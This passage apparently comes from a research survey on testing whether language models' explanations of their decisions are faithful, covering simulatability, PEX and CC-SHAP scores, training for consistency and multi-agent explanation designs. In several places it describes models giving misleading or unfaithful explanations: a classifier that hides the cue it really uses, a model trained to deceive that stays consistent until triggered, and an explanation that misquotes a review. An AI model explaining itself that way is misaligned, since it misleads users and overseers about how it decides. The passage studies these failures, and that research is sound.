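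$$\text{PN}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[M(x_{-f}^{(t)}) \neq y\big], \qquad \text{PS}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[M(x_{+f}^{(t)}) = y\big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is the number of valid replies in three trials.

Suppose a model recommends advisor 4 to a client and cites the client's age. The researchers move the age to the opposite end of the scale and ask three times. If the model recommends advisors 4, 9 and 9, the answer changes in two of three trials, so the necessity score is 0.67. They then restore the original age, mark the other 17 fields of the profile as unknown and ask three more times. If the model recommends advisors 4, 2 and 7, it keeps its original answer once, so the sufficiency score is 0.33.

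Neither the necessity score nor the sufficiency score is enough by itself. A classifier might call a hotel review deceptive if it either repeats the city's name or lacks detail. If a review does both, removing either fault leaves the label unchanged, so each fault has a necessity score of 0 even though each is sufficient. If the classifier instead required both faults, each would be necessary but neither would be sufficient. A developer who used only one score would wrongly conclude in one of these cases that the faults had no influence.

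The study used 100 invented client profiles for the advisor task and 100 invented prompts for the risk-rating task. Each invented prompt combined a harmless request with three or four risky passages, such as a request for illegal advice or an attempt to extract data. The eight models included Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers ran GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort and counted each as a separate model, so it contributes half of every average. These models are more recent than most of those in the cue tests, though stronger ones have appeared since. The researchers' prompt also told the models to consider whether the outcome would change if a factor were different, and whether that factor alone would determine it. The models were therefore ranking factors by roughly what the researchers measured, which a user who casually asks "why?" would not request.

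The researchers used the Spearman correlation to compare each model's ranking of its top three factors with the scores. The correlation is 1 if two rankings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Task | Correlation with necessity | Correlation with sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending an advisor | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Rating the risk of a prompt | 0.43 | 0.58 |

With three factors and no ties, swapping two adjacent factors in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation to 0.5. Three of the four averages are below that, so the models' rankings are better than random but often wrong.

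Models also left out influential factors. In 57.6% of advisor responses, at least one uncited field had a higher necessity score than the weakest cited field, and the figure for sufficiency was 58.1%. For risk ratings, the figures were 25.8% and 8.9%, partly because a prompt with at most four risky passages leaves little to omit. The comparison is strict in the advisor task because it compares the highest-scoring of 15 uncited fields with the lowest-scoring of three cited ones, and with three trials a weak field can score high by chance. Still, the three cited fields had an average necessity score of 0.584, barely above the 0.561 of the three strongest uncited fields. A developer who investigated only the cited fields could easily miss another field that was just as important.

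More reasoning improved the choice of factors. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 left out a field with a higher sufficiency score in 76% of its advisor responses, compared with 40% at high effort. Its ranking of the fields it cited did not improve steadily with more reasoning.

Counting citations can also mislead an operator about what drives a model's ratings. In the risk task, models cited attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules more often than any other risk, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice influenced the rating more by both measures. Pawar and colleagues suggest that the models may cite whatever seems most serious.

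Necessity scores depend on how researchers change the input. In the risk task, replacing the top-ranked passage with one from a contrasting category changed the rating about 71% of the time, compared with 31% when the replacement was of the same kind. Any change in the rating also counts equally, even one from 3 to 4 on the five-point scale.

### Predicting the model's next answer

A reader should be able to use a faithful explanation to predict how the model will answer related questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls this counterfactual simulatability. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 answers that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people rarely eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answers that pork belly isn't hard to find there.

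To score an explanation, Chen and colleagues had language models write follow-up questions and asked people what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each. Precision is the share of these implied answers that match the model's actual answers. If an explanation implies answers to six of ten questions and the model gives five of those answers, precision is 5/6, or 83%, and the other four questions don't count. A second measure, generality, is higher when the questions an explanation covers are more varied. "Humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork", whether or not the model's answers are consistent with it.

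On yes-or-no questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Explanations written before the answer were no more precise overall than those written afterwards. To test the measure, the researchers made models justify the answer they had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can detect a bad explanation. Human ratings of plausibility could not replace it, because their correlation with precision was only about 0.02. These models are now old, but the result illustrates the danger of training models on people's approval of their explanations.

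High precision can also come from questions that anyone could have answered without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues therefore measure how much the explanation adds. An observer, in practice another language model, sees the original case, the model's answer and a related case, and predicts the model's answer to the related case. The observer does this once with the explanation and once without. If $A_{\text{with}}$ and $A_{\text{without}}$ are the observer's accuracy in the two conditions, the normalized simulatability gain is

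$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

If an explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86, the gain is 0.06/0.20 = 0.30, so the explanation removes 30% of the observer's errors. The same six-point rise from 0.50 gives a gain of 0.06/0.50 = 0.12. A gain of 1 means the observer predicts perfectly with the explanation, 0 means the explanation doesn't help, and a negative value means it misleads the observer.

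Earlier studies often created related cases by inserting random words or having a model invent changes, which can produce nonsense such as a patient with a medically impossible history. Mayne and colleagues instead used real records that differ from the original in at most two features. They collected 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, covering subjects such as heart disease, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas, and used five models as observers.

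Explanations helped observers predict all 18 models, with gains of 11.0% to 36.5%, corresponding to a rise in accuracy of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but the commercial models showed no clear trend. The gain varied more by subject, averaging 42.8% on diabetes cases and only 6.0% on moral dilemmas. For some combinations of model and dataset, it was indistinguishable from zero.

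But roughly 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five observers, as with the swerving car. On the income task, these failures were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but no more common when they differed in race, sex or age. The models may simply have had trouble explaining how they used the most relevant facts, and most of the evidence suggests they weren't hiding prejudice.

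Even a perfect explanation would not let an observer predict a model's answers perfectly, because the model may answer the same question differently on different runs. To estimate this limit, Mayne and colleagues ran two open models repeatedly and calculated how well an observer would do by always predicting each question's most common answer. The highest possible gain was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, while the models' actual gains were 35.6% and 34.9%. Randomness therefore accounts for about 22 of the 64 points between Qwen and a perfect score, and 9 of the 65 points for Gemma.

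The gain is an average, so a user can't use it to decide whether to trust a particular explanation. An explanation might also help by supplying facts about the case that have nothing to do with the model. Mayne and colleagues tested this by substituting other models' explanations, which helped slightly less. The models in this study also had no obvious reason to hide how they decided. A model that had such a reason could give accurate explanations on diabetes and misleading ones on the topics where it had something to hide.

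### Which explanations help, and whom

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used the same approach to compare several kinds of explanation. Three small open models answered questions about short passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions, as a range across the three models.

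| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The sentence with the highest attribution score | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution result rewritten in fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The word or phrase with the highest attribution score | −1.1 to 0.6 |

A fixed template that quoted the most influential sentence was far more useful than the model's own post-hoc explanation. Putting the attribution results into better English removed most of the benefit, so fluency did not indicate usefulness.

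The large gains for step-by-step reasoning call for some caution because much of the benefit came from information about the passage. In one example, the model reasoned that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The follow-up question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, so the observer could tell from this reasoning that the model would decline to answer. Llama's reasoning also raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy at predicting the other two models by an average of 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 points for predicting Llama itself.

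People may benefit much less from explanations than language models do. In an earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The volunteers' accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a normalized gain of only about 5%. With 700 predictions in each condition, that is roughly 15 more correct answers, which could be due to chance. But their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

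The volunteers' comments suggest why. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the follow-up question. They were little use when the follow-up changed a condition they hadn't mentioned, and a persuasive detail sometimes led volunteers away from a correct guess. The type of follow-up also mattered, since volunteers without an explanation were right 82% of the time when the question changed only a word, such as "all" to "some", and 36% when it reversed a background assumption.

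Language models given the same task improved far more. Post-hoc explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by 31.5 percentage points on average and a stronger model's by 15.6. Some of this improvement may have come from the models being more willing to guess once they had an explanation. On one kind of question, the weaker model was right only 40.5% of the time without an explanation, below the 50% expected from random guessing. On the questions the volunteers also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. The gains that Mayne and colleagues report are therefore stronger evidence that explanations contain useful information than that human readers can use it.

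### Three disputed assumptions

Herrewijnen and colleagues object that most existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for language models. They start from three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg had identified behind such tests, without necessarily endorsing them:

1. The model assumption: two models make the same predictions exactly when they reason in the same way.
2. The prediction assumption: a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs exactly when its reasoning is similar.
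3. The linearity assumption: some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, all three fail. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so a single run is poor evidence of how it reasons. Inputs that look similar to a person may not be similar to the model. A model may also rely on what it learned in training rather than on the input. For example, some models still report a sentiment after researchers remove every word that expresses one. Deleting words can also make a text so unnatural that the model refuses to answer or behaves in ways it otherwise wouldn't.

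The objection is strongest against necessity and sufficiency scores, since changing one factor at a time reveals little about factors that work in combination. The sufficiency score for the advisor task is the most doubtful of these measures, because a profile with 17 of its 18 fields marked unknown is nothing like a real client. The necessity score for that task is less doubtful, because Pawar and colleagues replaced each value with another valid one. When they blanked out the value instead, on two of the models, the scores were lower but still fell from the first cited factor to the third. Running three trials per change also offers a little protection against randomness.

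The point about learned knowledge is less damaging to the test than it seems. If a model cites certain words and gives the same answer without them, the explanation may be wrong, in which case the test has worked correctly. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept this reading. The exception is an answer with several sufficient causes. In the review with two faults, for example, a cited fault can be a real cause even though removing it doesn't change the answer.

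Cue tests don't need the linearity assumption, because they add a hint without dividing the input into independent parts. They are still open to the other two criticisms, because an added sentence might change the answer whatever it says, and a single run can't distinguish that effect from chance. Counting only answers that switch to the hinted option removes many of these false positives, and repeated runs would remove more.

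Herrewijnen and colleagues leave simulatability out of their discussion, explaining in a footnote that they consider it rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. The test by Mayne and colleagues avoids much of their criticism. Its related cases are real records, two features can change at once, and the researchers estimated the effect of randomness for two of the models. It still relies on something like the prediction assumption, since a reason given for one patient can help predict the model's decision about another only if the model treats similar patients in similar ways.

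A developer testing whether "Chicago" affects the label on a hotel review could allow for most of these problems. Replacing "Chicago" with "the city" keeps the review natural, and running each version 100 times shows how much the label varies when the text stays the same. The developer should also test an equally small change that shouldn't matter, such as removing a comma. If replacing the city's name changes the label in 40 runs and removing the comma changes it in 35, the name has little effect of its own. If removing the comma changes it in only two, an explanation that doesn't mention the city's name omits an important factor.

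## Whether consistent explanations are faithful

Testing whether the word "Chicago" affects a label takes a developer several hundred runs, and the developer must already suspect that word. Comparing a model's explanations takes less work and doesn't require suspecting a particular word. Without further assumptions, however, the developer can't infer that contradictory explanations are always unfaithful or that consistent ones are usually faithful. If both inferences held, this comparison could replace most other tests.

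### Conflicting explanations that are both faithful

Camburu and colleagues conclude that when a model gives two contradictory explanations, either at least one of them misdescribes how the model decided, or the model decided badly in at least one of the two cases. The explanations alone are not enough to tell which.

They illustrate this with a model that says both "there is a dog" and "there is no dog" about the same picture. Suppose the picture does contain a dog. The model may detect it when asked about an animal and miss it when asked about a Husky. Each explanation then accurately reports what the model detected when it answered. "There is no dog" is false about the picture but faithful to the model, so a developer who tried to fix the explanations would be working on the wrong part of the system.

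Both explanations can be faithful because they are about the picture. But if a model says that the city's name was the main reason for a single labeling decision, and also that it played no part in that decision, one of the statements must be unfaithful.

The swerving car is a harder case. Mayne and colleagues call GPT-5.2's explanation unfaithful because the model broke its own rule against active measures in the second version of the dilemma. But the model may have applied that rule in the first version, so the explanation could be true of the decision it was given for. Whether it counts as faithful depends on whether an explanation has to match one decision or the model's general way of deciding. Mayne and colleagues measure the second, which is what a reader needs in order to predict what the model will do.

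Jacovi and Goldberg derive from the prediction assumption that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. The two conflicting explanations of the Omni Chicago review would count as unfaithful under this rule, but the rule depends on the model having reasoned the same way both times. They add that the assumption is more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, since proof would require checking a vast number of inputs.

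### An explanation that fits either answer

Zhao and Daumé have a stricter requirement. They hold that a faithful explanation cannot support both an answer and its opposite, which rules out GPT-4's "uses a lot of positive language" as a reason for calling a hotel review truthful or deceptive. They therefore conclude that every explanation with a negative PEX score, meaning that reading it makes the model less confident in its own answer, is unfaithful as a matter of logic. That conclusion needs at least four premises:

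1. Explaining an answer means explaining why the model gave it instead of the opposite answer.
2. The explanation includes everything that decided between the two.
3. The model reacts to a sentence about a feature in the same way as it reacted to the feature itself.
4. The explanation adds something that the model had not already taken into account.

The first is a respectable view of explanation, which Zhao and Daumé take from research on how people explain things. The second fails when a real cause doesn't favour either answer by itself. Suppose a classifier follows this rule:

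| Positive language | Concrete details | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A lot | Few | Deceptive |
| A lot | Many | Genuine |
| Little | Few | Genuine |
| Little | Many | Deceptive |

Toning down the language of a very positive review changes its label from "deceptive" to "genuine" if the review has few details, and from "genuine" to "deceptive" if it has many. Positive language is therefore a cause of the label in both cases, and the explanation "It uses a lot of positive language" is incomplete but not false. A user is right to want the explanation to mention the amount of detail too, but it still seems wrong to call the explanation unfaithful.

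Adding the missing half doesn't guarantee a good PEX score, because of the fourth premise. The model's input includes the review both with and without the explanation. If the model has already applied the rule, a sentence stating that the language is positive and the details are few adds no new information. The model's confidence shouldn't change, so a complete and faithful explanation could score zero.

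A clearly negative score is better evidence of a problem. In one of Zhao and Daumé's examples, Mistral labelled a review truthful and gave as one reason that the reviewer recommended a Holiday Inn Express instead. The explanation scored −2.7, and Zhao and Daumé note that mentions of other hotels often go with the label "deceptive". If the recommendation really counted against "truthful", Mistral supported its label with evidence that had favoured the opposite one. But this still depends on the third premise, and Mistral might respond differently to a remark about the recommendation than to the recommendation itself.

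### A model that never contradicts itself

The inference from consistency to faithfulness is even weaker. A classifier could label a review deceptive whenever it names the city at least twice, yet never mention the city in its explanations. It could always cite "too little concrete detail" for reviews it labels deceptive and "plenty of concrete detail" for those it labels genuine. A user who submitted the same review a thousand times, or reworded the question, would always get the same label and the same unfaithful explanation.

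Repetition can't expose this classifier because every run applies the same two rules, one for the label and one for the explanation. Suppose that in 95 of 100 reviews, the ones that name the city twice are also the ones short on detail. On those 95, the classifier produces the same text as one that relies on detail, so the two can differ only on the other five. One of those five might be a detailed review that names Chicago three times, where a reader could see that the complaint about missing detail is false. If the stock reason were harder to check, such as an insincere tone, the reader would lose that clue, and the developer would have to change the city's name and see whether the label changed.

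Agreement among a model's explanations is weak evidence that they are faithful, but it is stronger evidence if an explanation agrees with the model's answers to new cases, provided those cases separate the cited factor from other factors that could explain the answers.

### What faithfulness tests measure

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that the established tests of faithfulness measure only consistency. The tests change a model's input or its reasoning trace and check whether the outputs remain consistent. They don't measure what happens inside the network, where the answer and the explanation may come from different parameters. A model trained to deceive could also give consistent explanations until something triggers the hidden behaviour. Parcalabescu and Frank compare passing such a test to a police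 interview in which the suspect hasn't slipped up yet.

They are right that self-consistency isn't sufficient for faithfulness, as the imaginary classifier illustrates. But they also consider it necessary. The example of the dog that the model saw only once shows that this is too strong if self-consistency includes agreement between explanations.

To support the argument, they ran the existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. Four of the tests alter the reasoning trace. If the model relies on the trace, cutting it short, inserting a mistake or replacing it with dots should change the answer, while paraphrasing it should not. On one task, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, always passed the paraphrasing test and never passed the other three, because it gave the same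 answer whatever happened to the trace. The tests clearly aren't interchangeable, but their disagreement doesn't prove that they measure something other than faithfulness, since each might capture a part of it.

Parcalabescu and Frank's alternative, CC-SHAP, compares the words that influenced the answer with the words that influenced the explanation:

1. Use SHAP to estimate how much each input token contributed to the answer, then divide by the total size of all contributions so that they can be compared.
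2. Do the same for every token of the explanation, and average the results for each input token.
3. Measure how similar the two lists of contributions are.

If $p_j$ is the contribution of input token $j$ to the answer and $e_j$ its average contribution to the explanation, the score is their cosine similarity:

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j p_j\, e_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j p_j^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j e_j^2}}$$

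The score ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose "Chicago", "dreadful" and "beds" contribute 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to the label. The score is 0.43 if they contribute 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 to the explanation, and 0.98 if they contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

On three of the tasks, the models' average CC-SHAP scores ranged from −0.21 to 0.35, so the words that influenced the answers matched poorly with the words that influenced the explanations. Llama 2 and Mistral mostly scored higher in their chat versions than in their base versions, and size made no clear difference. GPT-2 had the highest average, which suggests that the score isn't a general measure of quality. CC-SHAP took about four minutes per example, but its results varied much less between runs than those of the other tests.

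CC-SHAP has the advantage of not requiring researchers to choose altered inputs, but it doesn't account for the explanation's meaning. If the word "Chicago" strongly influenced both the label and a sentence about exaggerated complaints, the score would be high even though the sentence never mentions the city. Parcalabescu and Frank themselves describe CC-SHAP as another measure of self-consistency, though one that comes a step closer to the model's workings.

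### Replies to the argument

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) responds directly to Parcalabescu and Frank. It argues that if changing an input changes the model's output probabilities, the model's real reasoning process depends on that input, and researchers can check whether the explanation reflects this. The paper also warns that looking inside a model does not guarantee accuracy. One method for finding what a model knows from its internal states picked up features unrelated to knowledge.

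The reply seems right within limits. For example, Madsen and colleagues, who explicitly use consistency checks to measure faithfulness, asked Llama 2 whether a candidate was suited to a senior software job, and it answered no. Asked for an edit of at most five words that would change its answer, it replaced the candidate's biology degree with one in computer science. In a new conversation, it answered yes to the edited résumé. Unless the answer changed by chance, the degree affected the decision, and the researchers could learn this without examining the network's internals. But the check doesn't show whether features that nobody changed affected the decision, or how a model behaves when it isn't being tested.

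The dispute would be easier to settle with cases where the faithful explanation is known. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) created some by giving models false beliefs. One version of a model believes that Rihanna is a researcher and another that she is a lawyer. Both answer no to "Is Rihanna a singer?", but "she is a researcher" is faithful only to the first. A good measure should score that explanation higher for the first model than for the second. Zaman and Srivastava counted how often each measure did so, where chance would give 0.5.

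None of the seven measures tested on two models and four tasks beat chance throughout. The paraphrasing test did best, scoring significantly above chance (0.5) in five of eight comparisons. CC-SHAP scored between 0.32 and 0.94, but both extremes come from the one task where the models often did not adopt the false beliefs. On the other three tasks, it scored between 0.47 and 0.60, on average only slightly better than chance.

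Some of the worst results are misleading because Zaman and Srivastava count a tie as a failure, and a pass-or-fail test often gives both explanations the same verdict. When they replaced the pass-or-fail version of the dots test with one based on probabilities, the test's score on the factual questions rose from 0.008 to 0.824 for one model. The study is good evidence against relying on any single measure, but it does little to show that pass-or-fail tests are worse than guessing.

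*Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) comes closer to what Parcalabescu and Frank ask for, because it changes the model's weights. The method makes the model unlearn the information in one step of its reasoning trace, then answer the question again without writing a trace. If the answer changes, the model relied on that information even when it wasn't written down. The method can't find a cause that isn't in the trace.

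### Training for consistency

If consistency and faithfulness are separate properties, training a model for one might leave the other unchanged. Chen and colleagues, who gave the example of the sparrows and penguins, trained Llama 2 13B to be more consistent through a method they call explanation-consistency finetuning:

1. Start with a question and an explanation, such as "Can sparrows fly?" and "all birds can fly".
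2. Have GPT-4 write related questions that the explanation would answer, such as "Can penguins fly?"
3. Have Claude 2 answer them in line with the original explanation: "all birds can fly so penguins can fly".
4. Fine-tune Llama 2 on the resulting questions, answers and explanations.

The share of follow-up answers that fit the explanation rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on the four training datasets, and from 76.1% to 79.4% on seven others. Accuracy also rose by two to three percentage points on average, but the gains in accuracy and consistency were unrelated across examples. When Llama 2 generated its own training data, consistency on one dataset improved by 4.4% in relative terms, but accuracy fell by 5.4%.

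The penguin example shows why greater consistency isn't always better. The model originally gave a correct answer about penguins but a wrong explanation about birds, and the training example keeps the explanation and changes the answer to match.

Something similar happened with a question about whether one superhero film came out after another. The model's explanations before and after training cited the same two release dates and differed only in whether they gave the films' full titles. Consistency rose from 0.06 to 0.95 because the model changed its answers to the follow-up questions. The explanation may have become more faithful, if the new answers depend on the dates. But training changed the model's answers to fit the explanation, so a user who wants to know why the old model gave its answers is no better off.

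*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) separates these effects to some extent. It trained models so that the input words influencing their explanations would match those influencing their answers, much as in CC-SHAP. The match improved most when the trained model both made and explained the decisions, and less when it explained decisions made by the original model, so part of the gain seems to depend on changing the decisions. The gain also depended on the attribution method. For Llama 3.1 8B on commonsense questions, the average match improved by 13% when measured with LIME and by 2.7% with another method.

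### Preference training on PEX

Zhao and Daumé kept the decisions fixed and trained only the explanations. Their method has five steps:

1. Fine-tune a model to label reviews, and keep this version as the classifier.
2. For each review and label, sample 80 explanations, half of them at a higher temperature for variety.
3. Rank the explanations by PEX. For hotel reviews, treat the top 10% as good and the bottom 10% as bad; for Amazon product reviews, use the top and bottom 5%.
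4. Form eight pairs per review, each with one good and one bad explanation. For hotel reviews, drop any pair whose scores are both above or both below zero.
5. Train a copy of the model with direct preference optimization, which makes the good explanation in each pair more likely and the bad one less likely.

They then tested whether the new explanations were more faithful, using a form of simulatability. A student model saw 10 or 20 reviews with the classifier's labels and explanations, and learned to reproduce both. It then predicted the classifier's labels for new reviews without explanations. If the explanations carry information about how the classifier decides, they should help the student imitate the classifier better. The table compares explanations before and after the preference training.

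| Model and reviews | Average PEX | Change in PEX, relative to the size of the starting score | Student's F1 | Change in F1, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, hotels | −5.6 to −0.5 | 91% | 66.2 to 69.8 | 3.6 |
| Llama 2, hotels | −3.9 to 2.7 | 169% | 58.3 to 63.4 | 5.1 |
| Yi-1.5, hotels | 1.3 to 5.1 | 292% | 66.0 to 70.9 | 4.9 |
| Mistral, products | −6.5 to −3.7 | 43% | 85.2 to 86.7 | 1.5 |
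| Llama 2, products | −4.4 to −1.8 | 59% | 89.2 to 91.6 | 2.4 |
| Yi-1.5, products | −1.7 to 0.1 | 106% | 75.5 to 85.2 | 9.7 |

Zhao and Daumé summarise these results as an improvement of 43% to 292% in consistency and of up to 9.7% in faithfulness. These figures are on different scales, so the gap between them doesn't show that most of the extra consistency was superficial. The consistency percentages are relative to the starting score, so a small rise from a score near zero produces a large percentage. Yi-1.5's 292% improvement on hotel reviews is a rise of 3.8, smaller than the rise of 6.6 behind Llama 2's 169%. The faithfulness figures are absolute differences in F1, which can't exceed 100.

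PEX and F1 also have different units. PEX is a logarithm of odds, so a rise of 1.8 multiplies the odds by about 6 and a rise of 6.6 multiplies them by about 735. F1 cannot rise above a perfect score, and its gains close about 10% to 40% of the student's distance from that score. No conversion between PEX and F1 would make the size of the gap meaningful.

Both measures improved in all six cases, so training on PEX did not make explanations more consistent while worsening their results on this test. But larger gains in one measure did not reliably accompany larger gains in the other, and the largest improvement in F1 came with the smallest improvement in PEX. Even after a 43% improvement, Mistral's explanations for product reviews averaged −3.7, which means they typically counted against the labels they were supposed to support.

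The F1 gains could also have a cause other than faithfulness. PEX gives higher scores to text that the model associates with one label and not the other. Such text could help a student learn which kinds of review get which label, even if it didn't describe how the classifier labeled any particular review. Zhao and Daumé's test can't rule this out, because it evaluates whole sets of explanations and not single ones.

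One of the paper's examples gives some reason for concern, because the more consistent explanation seems to misquote the review. For the review that mentioned the Holiday Inn Express, the explanation scored −2.7 before training and 2.0 after. The new explanation left out the rival hotel and cited the reviewer's emotional response, quoting a phrase about the "gift" of a wall of windows. In the passage printed in the paper, the reviewer complains about the "view" of walls of windows, and the word "gift" doesn't appear.

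### Whether the gains carry over

A model could improve on PEX without improving on other measures of consistency. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models on one measure at a time and checked the rest. The measures were the four tests that alter the reasoning trace and the test that makes a model unlearn a step.

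Training on one of the four trace tests improved performance on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. But training models to react to inserted mistakes made them worse at the paraphrasing test in 8 of 12 cases, perhaps because the mistake test rewards changing the answer while the paraphrasing test rewards keeping it the same.

Training on a trace test improved the result of the unlearning test in 40 of 48 cases. This is some evidence that trace tests are related to a model's inner workings, although the gains were small. The largest average gain on the science questions was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 83% of the gain from training directly on the unlearning test. Training on the unlearning test transferred more reliably, improving the results of the trace tests and CC-SHAP in 47 of 55 cases.

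Sun and colleagues also read some of the reasoning traces. Before training, one model chose a spa trip as the best option for improving health, while reasoning that spas mostly offer aesthetic services and stress reduction. After training, it chose the same option, reasoning that rest is good for health. Most of the gains on the trace tests came from reasoning that fit the answer better in this way. The traces that improved most on those tests were rarely the ones that improved most on the unlearning test.

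## Multi-agent designs with a separate explanation agent

In all of these training methods, the model that made the decision, or a copy of it, also explains it. A developer can instead use a separate explanation agent, a component that explains the decisions of other components. This agent is usually a language model, and it works from whatever evidence the developer supplies.

An explanation agent can be a copy of the model it explains. If the developer starts a new conversation with a copy of the hotel classifier, pastes in attribution scores for the review of the Omni Chicago and asks it to explain them, the copy acts as an explanation agent. The model is explaining itself only when a user types "why?" under the label it gave. Anthropic's developer service already includes something close to an explanation agent, a separate model that summarizes reasoning traces, but its task is only to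 condense the text, not to find out what produced the answer.

A judge instead takes an answer or an explanation and returns a score or a verdict, as Claude Sonnet 4 did for the traces in Young's cue tests. Many explanation systems include a judge to check the text before a user sees it. In a debate, several models argue for different answers and respond to one another, usually to reach a better answer. The debate transcript would contain arguments about whether the hotel review is fake, but not about why the classifier called it fake.

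How much an explanation agent can learn about a classifier's decision depends mostly on what it can see besides the review and the label. If it sees only those two, it can explain the decision no better than any other reader could. It might write that the complaints sound exaggerated, but it could not find out that the classifier had reacted to the word "Chicago".

### Before language models

Researchers proposed separate explaining agents several years before chat models became common. The *1st International Workshop on EXplainable TRansparent Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* took place in Montreal in May 2019, a year after the European Union's data protection law came into effect. In the same year, Ciatto, Calegari and colleagues (2019), in *Towards XMAS*, set out a plan for explaining machine-learning systems through agents that reason with explicit logical rules:

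1. Extract rules from a trained predictor. For the hotel classifier, one rule might be that a review is deceptive if it names the city at least twice.
2. Give the rules to an agent as its beliefs, with one agent for each predictor.
3. Let the agents exchange arguments and counterarguments, and revise their beliefs when they lose one.
4. Let a person join the exchange, ask for reasons and challenge them.

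Ciatto and colleagues distinguish interpretation, which gives meaning to a predictor's numbers, from explanation, which is something one party does for another. They complain that most research stops at interpretation. Their paper is a plan and describes no working system. *An Abstract Framework for Agent-Based Explanations in AI*, a short follow-up by Ciatto, Calvaresi and colleagues (2020), proposed a framework for the two ideas.

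An explanation agent that reasons with logical rules can only give reasons that follow from those rules, even if the rules describe the predictor badly. Language models made it much easier to build agents that converse with people, but they introduced a new error, because a model can receive correct evidence and still write a sentence that contradicts it. Many newer systems therefore add another agent to check the text.

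### Rules and attribution scores turned into prose

The simplest modern designs run an established explanation method on a classifier and have language models put the result into words. Serafim, Férrer Filho and colleagues, in *MAINLE*, do this for classifiers that work on tables of data. Four agents work in sequence, and each receives only what the previous one passes on:

1. The Parser, a language model, collects the details of the case and its classification from the user, and asks for anything that is missing.
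2. The Explainer, which is ordinary software, confirms that the classifier really gives this answer. It then builds a small decision tree, a series of simple questions about the data, that imitates the classifier on similar cases. It also lists changes that would lead to a different answer.
3. The Translator, another language model, turns the tree into a detailed explanation.
4. The Simplifier, also a language model, rewrites this in everyday terms and answers the user's follow-up questions.

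In the paper's main example, a user asks why a classifier identified a flower with petals 6.3 cm long as the species *virginica*. The Simplifier replies that the petals are long and wide, the sepals are large, and the classifier is about 82% confident. When the user asks what would happen if the sepals were narrow, the Simplifier says the flower would probably be one of the two other species. It bases this answer on the explanation it already has, without running the classifier on the altered flower. The Simplifier is not told what kind of classifier it is explaining, and in another exchange it treats the classifier as if it were a decision tree.

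The study asked 25 people to rate both versions of an explanation from 1 to 5. The average simplicity rating rose from 2.8 for the Translator's version to 4.4 for the Simplifier's, and the Simplifier's version also scored better for conciseness and avoiding jargon. But the average completeness rating fell from 3.4 to 3.1. Four language models also rated explanations in the same way, and their judgments of completeness differed. When Serafim and colleagues asked them to choose the more complete version in 25 cases, Gemini 2.0 chose the simplified one 20 times and DeepSeek-R1 chose it once.

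These ratings measure plausibility. The raters could not tell whether the tree matched the classifier or whether the simplified text still matched the tree, and none of the four agents checks the final text. Serafim and colleagues say the tree caused no errors in their experiments, but they leave the effect of simplification on fidelity to future work.

*A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model writes an explanation and a different model checks it. The first model, the Explainer, receives the output of an explanation method as text, along with a description of the method and the data. The second, the Verifier, compares the explanation with that output. It looks for swapped or missing features, reversed effects and unsupported claims about causes, then accepts or rejects the text.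 If it rejects the text, it sends its reasons back to the Explainer, which tries again up to ten times.

The researchers tried this with five explanation methods, including word-by-word attributions for a film-review classifier. They checked by hand which explanations were faulty, so readers can work out how much each Verifier helped before any rewriting.

| Explainer | Verifier | Faulty explanations before checking | Faulty explanations among those accepted |
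|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | Qwen3 30B | 22.2% | 3.6% |
| gpt-oss 20B | DeepSeek-R1 14B | 22.2% | 22.0% |
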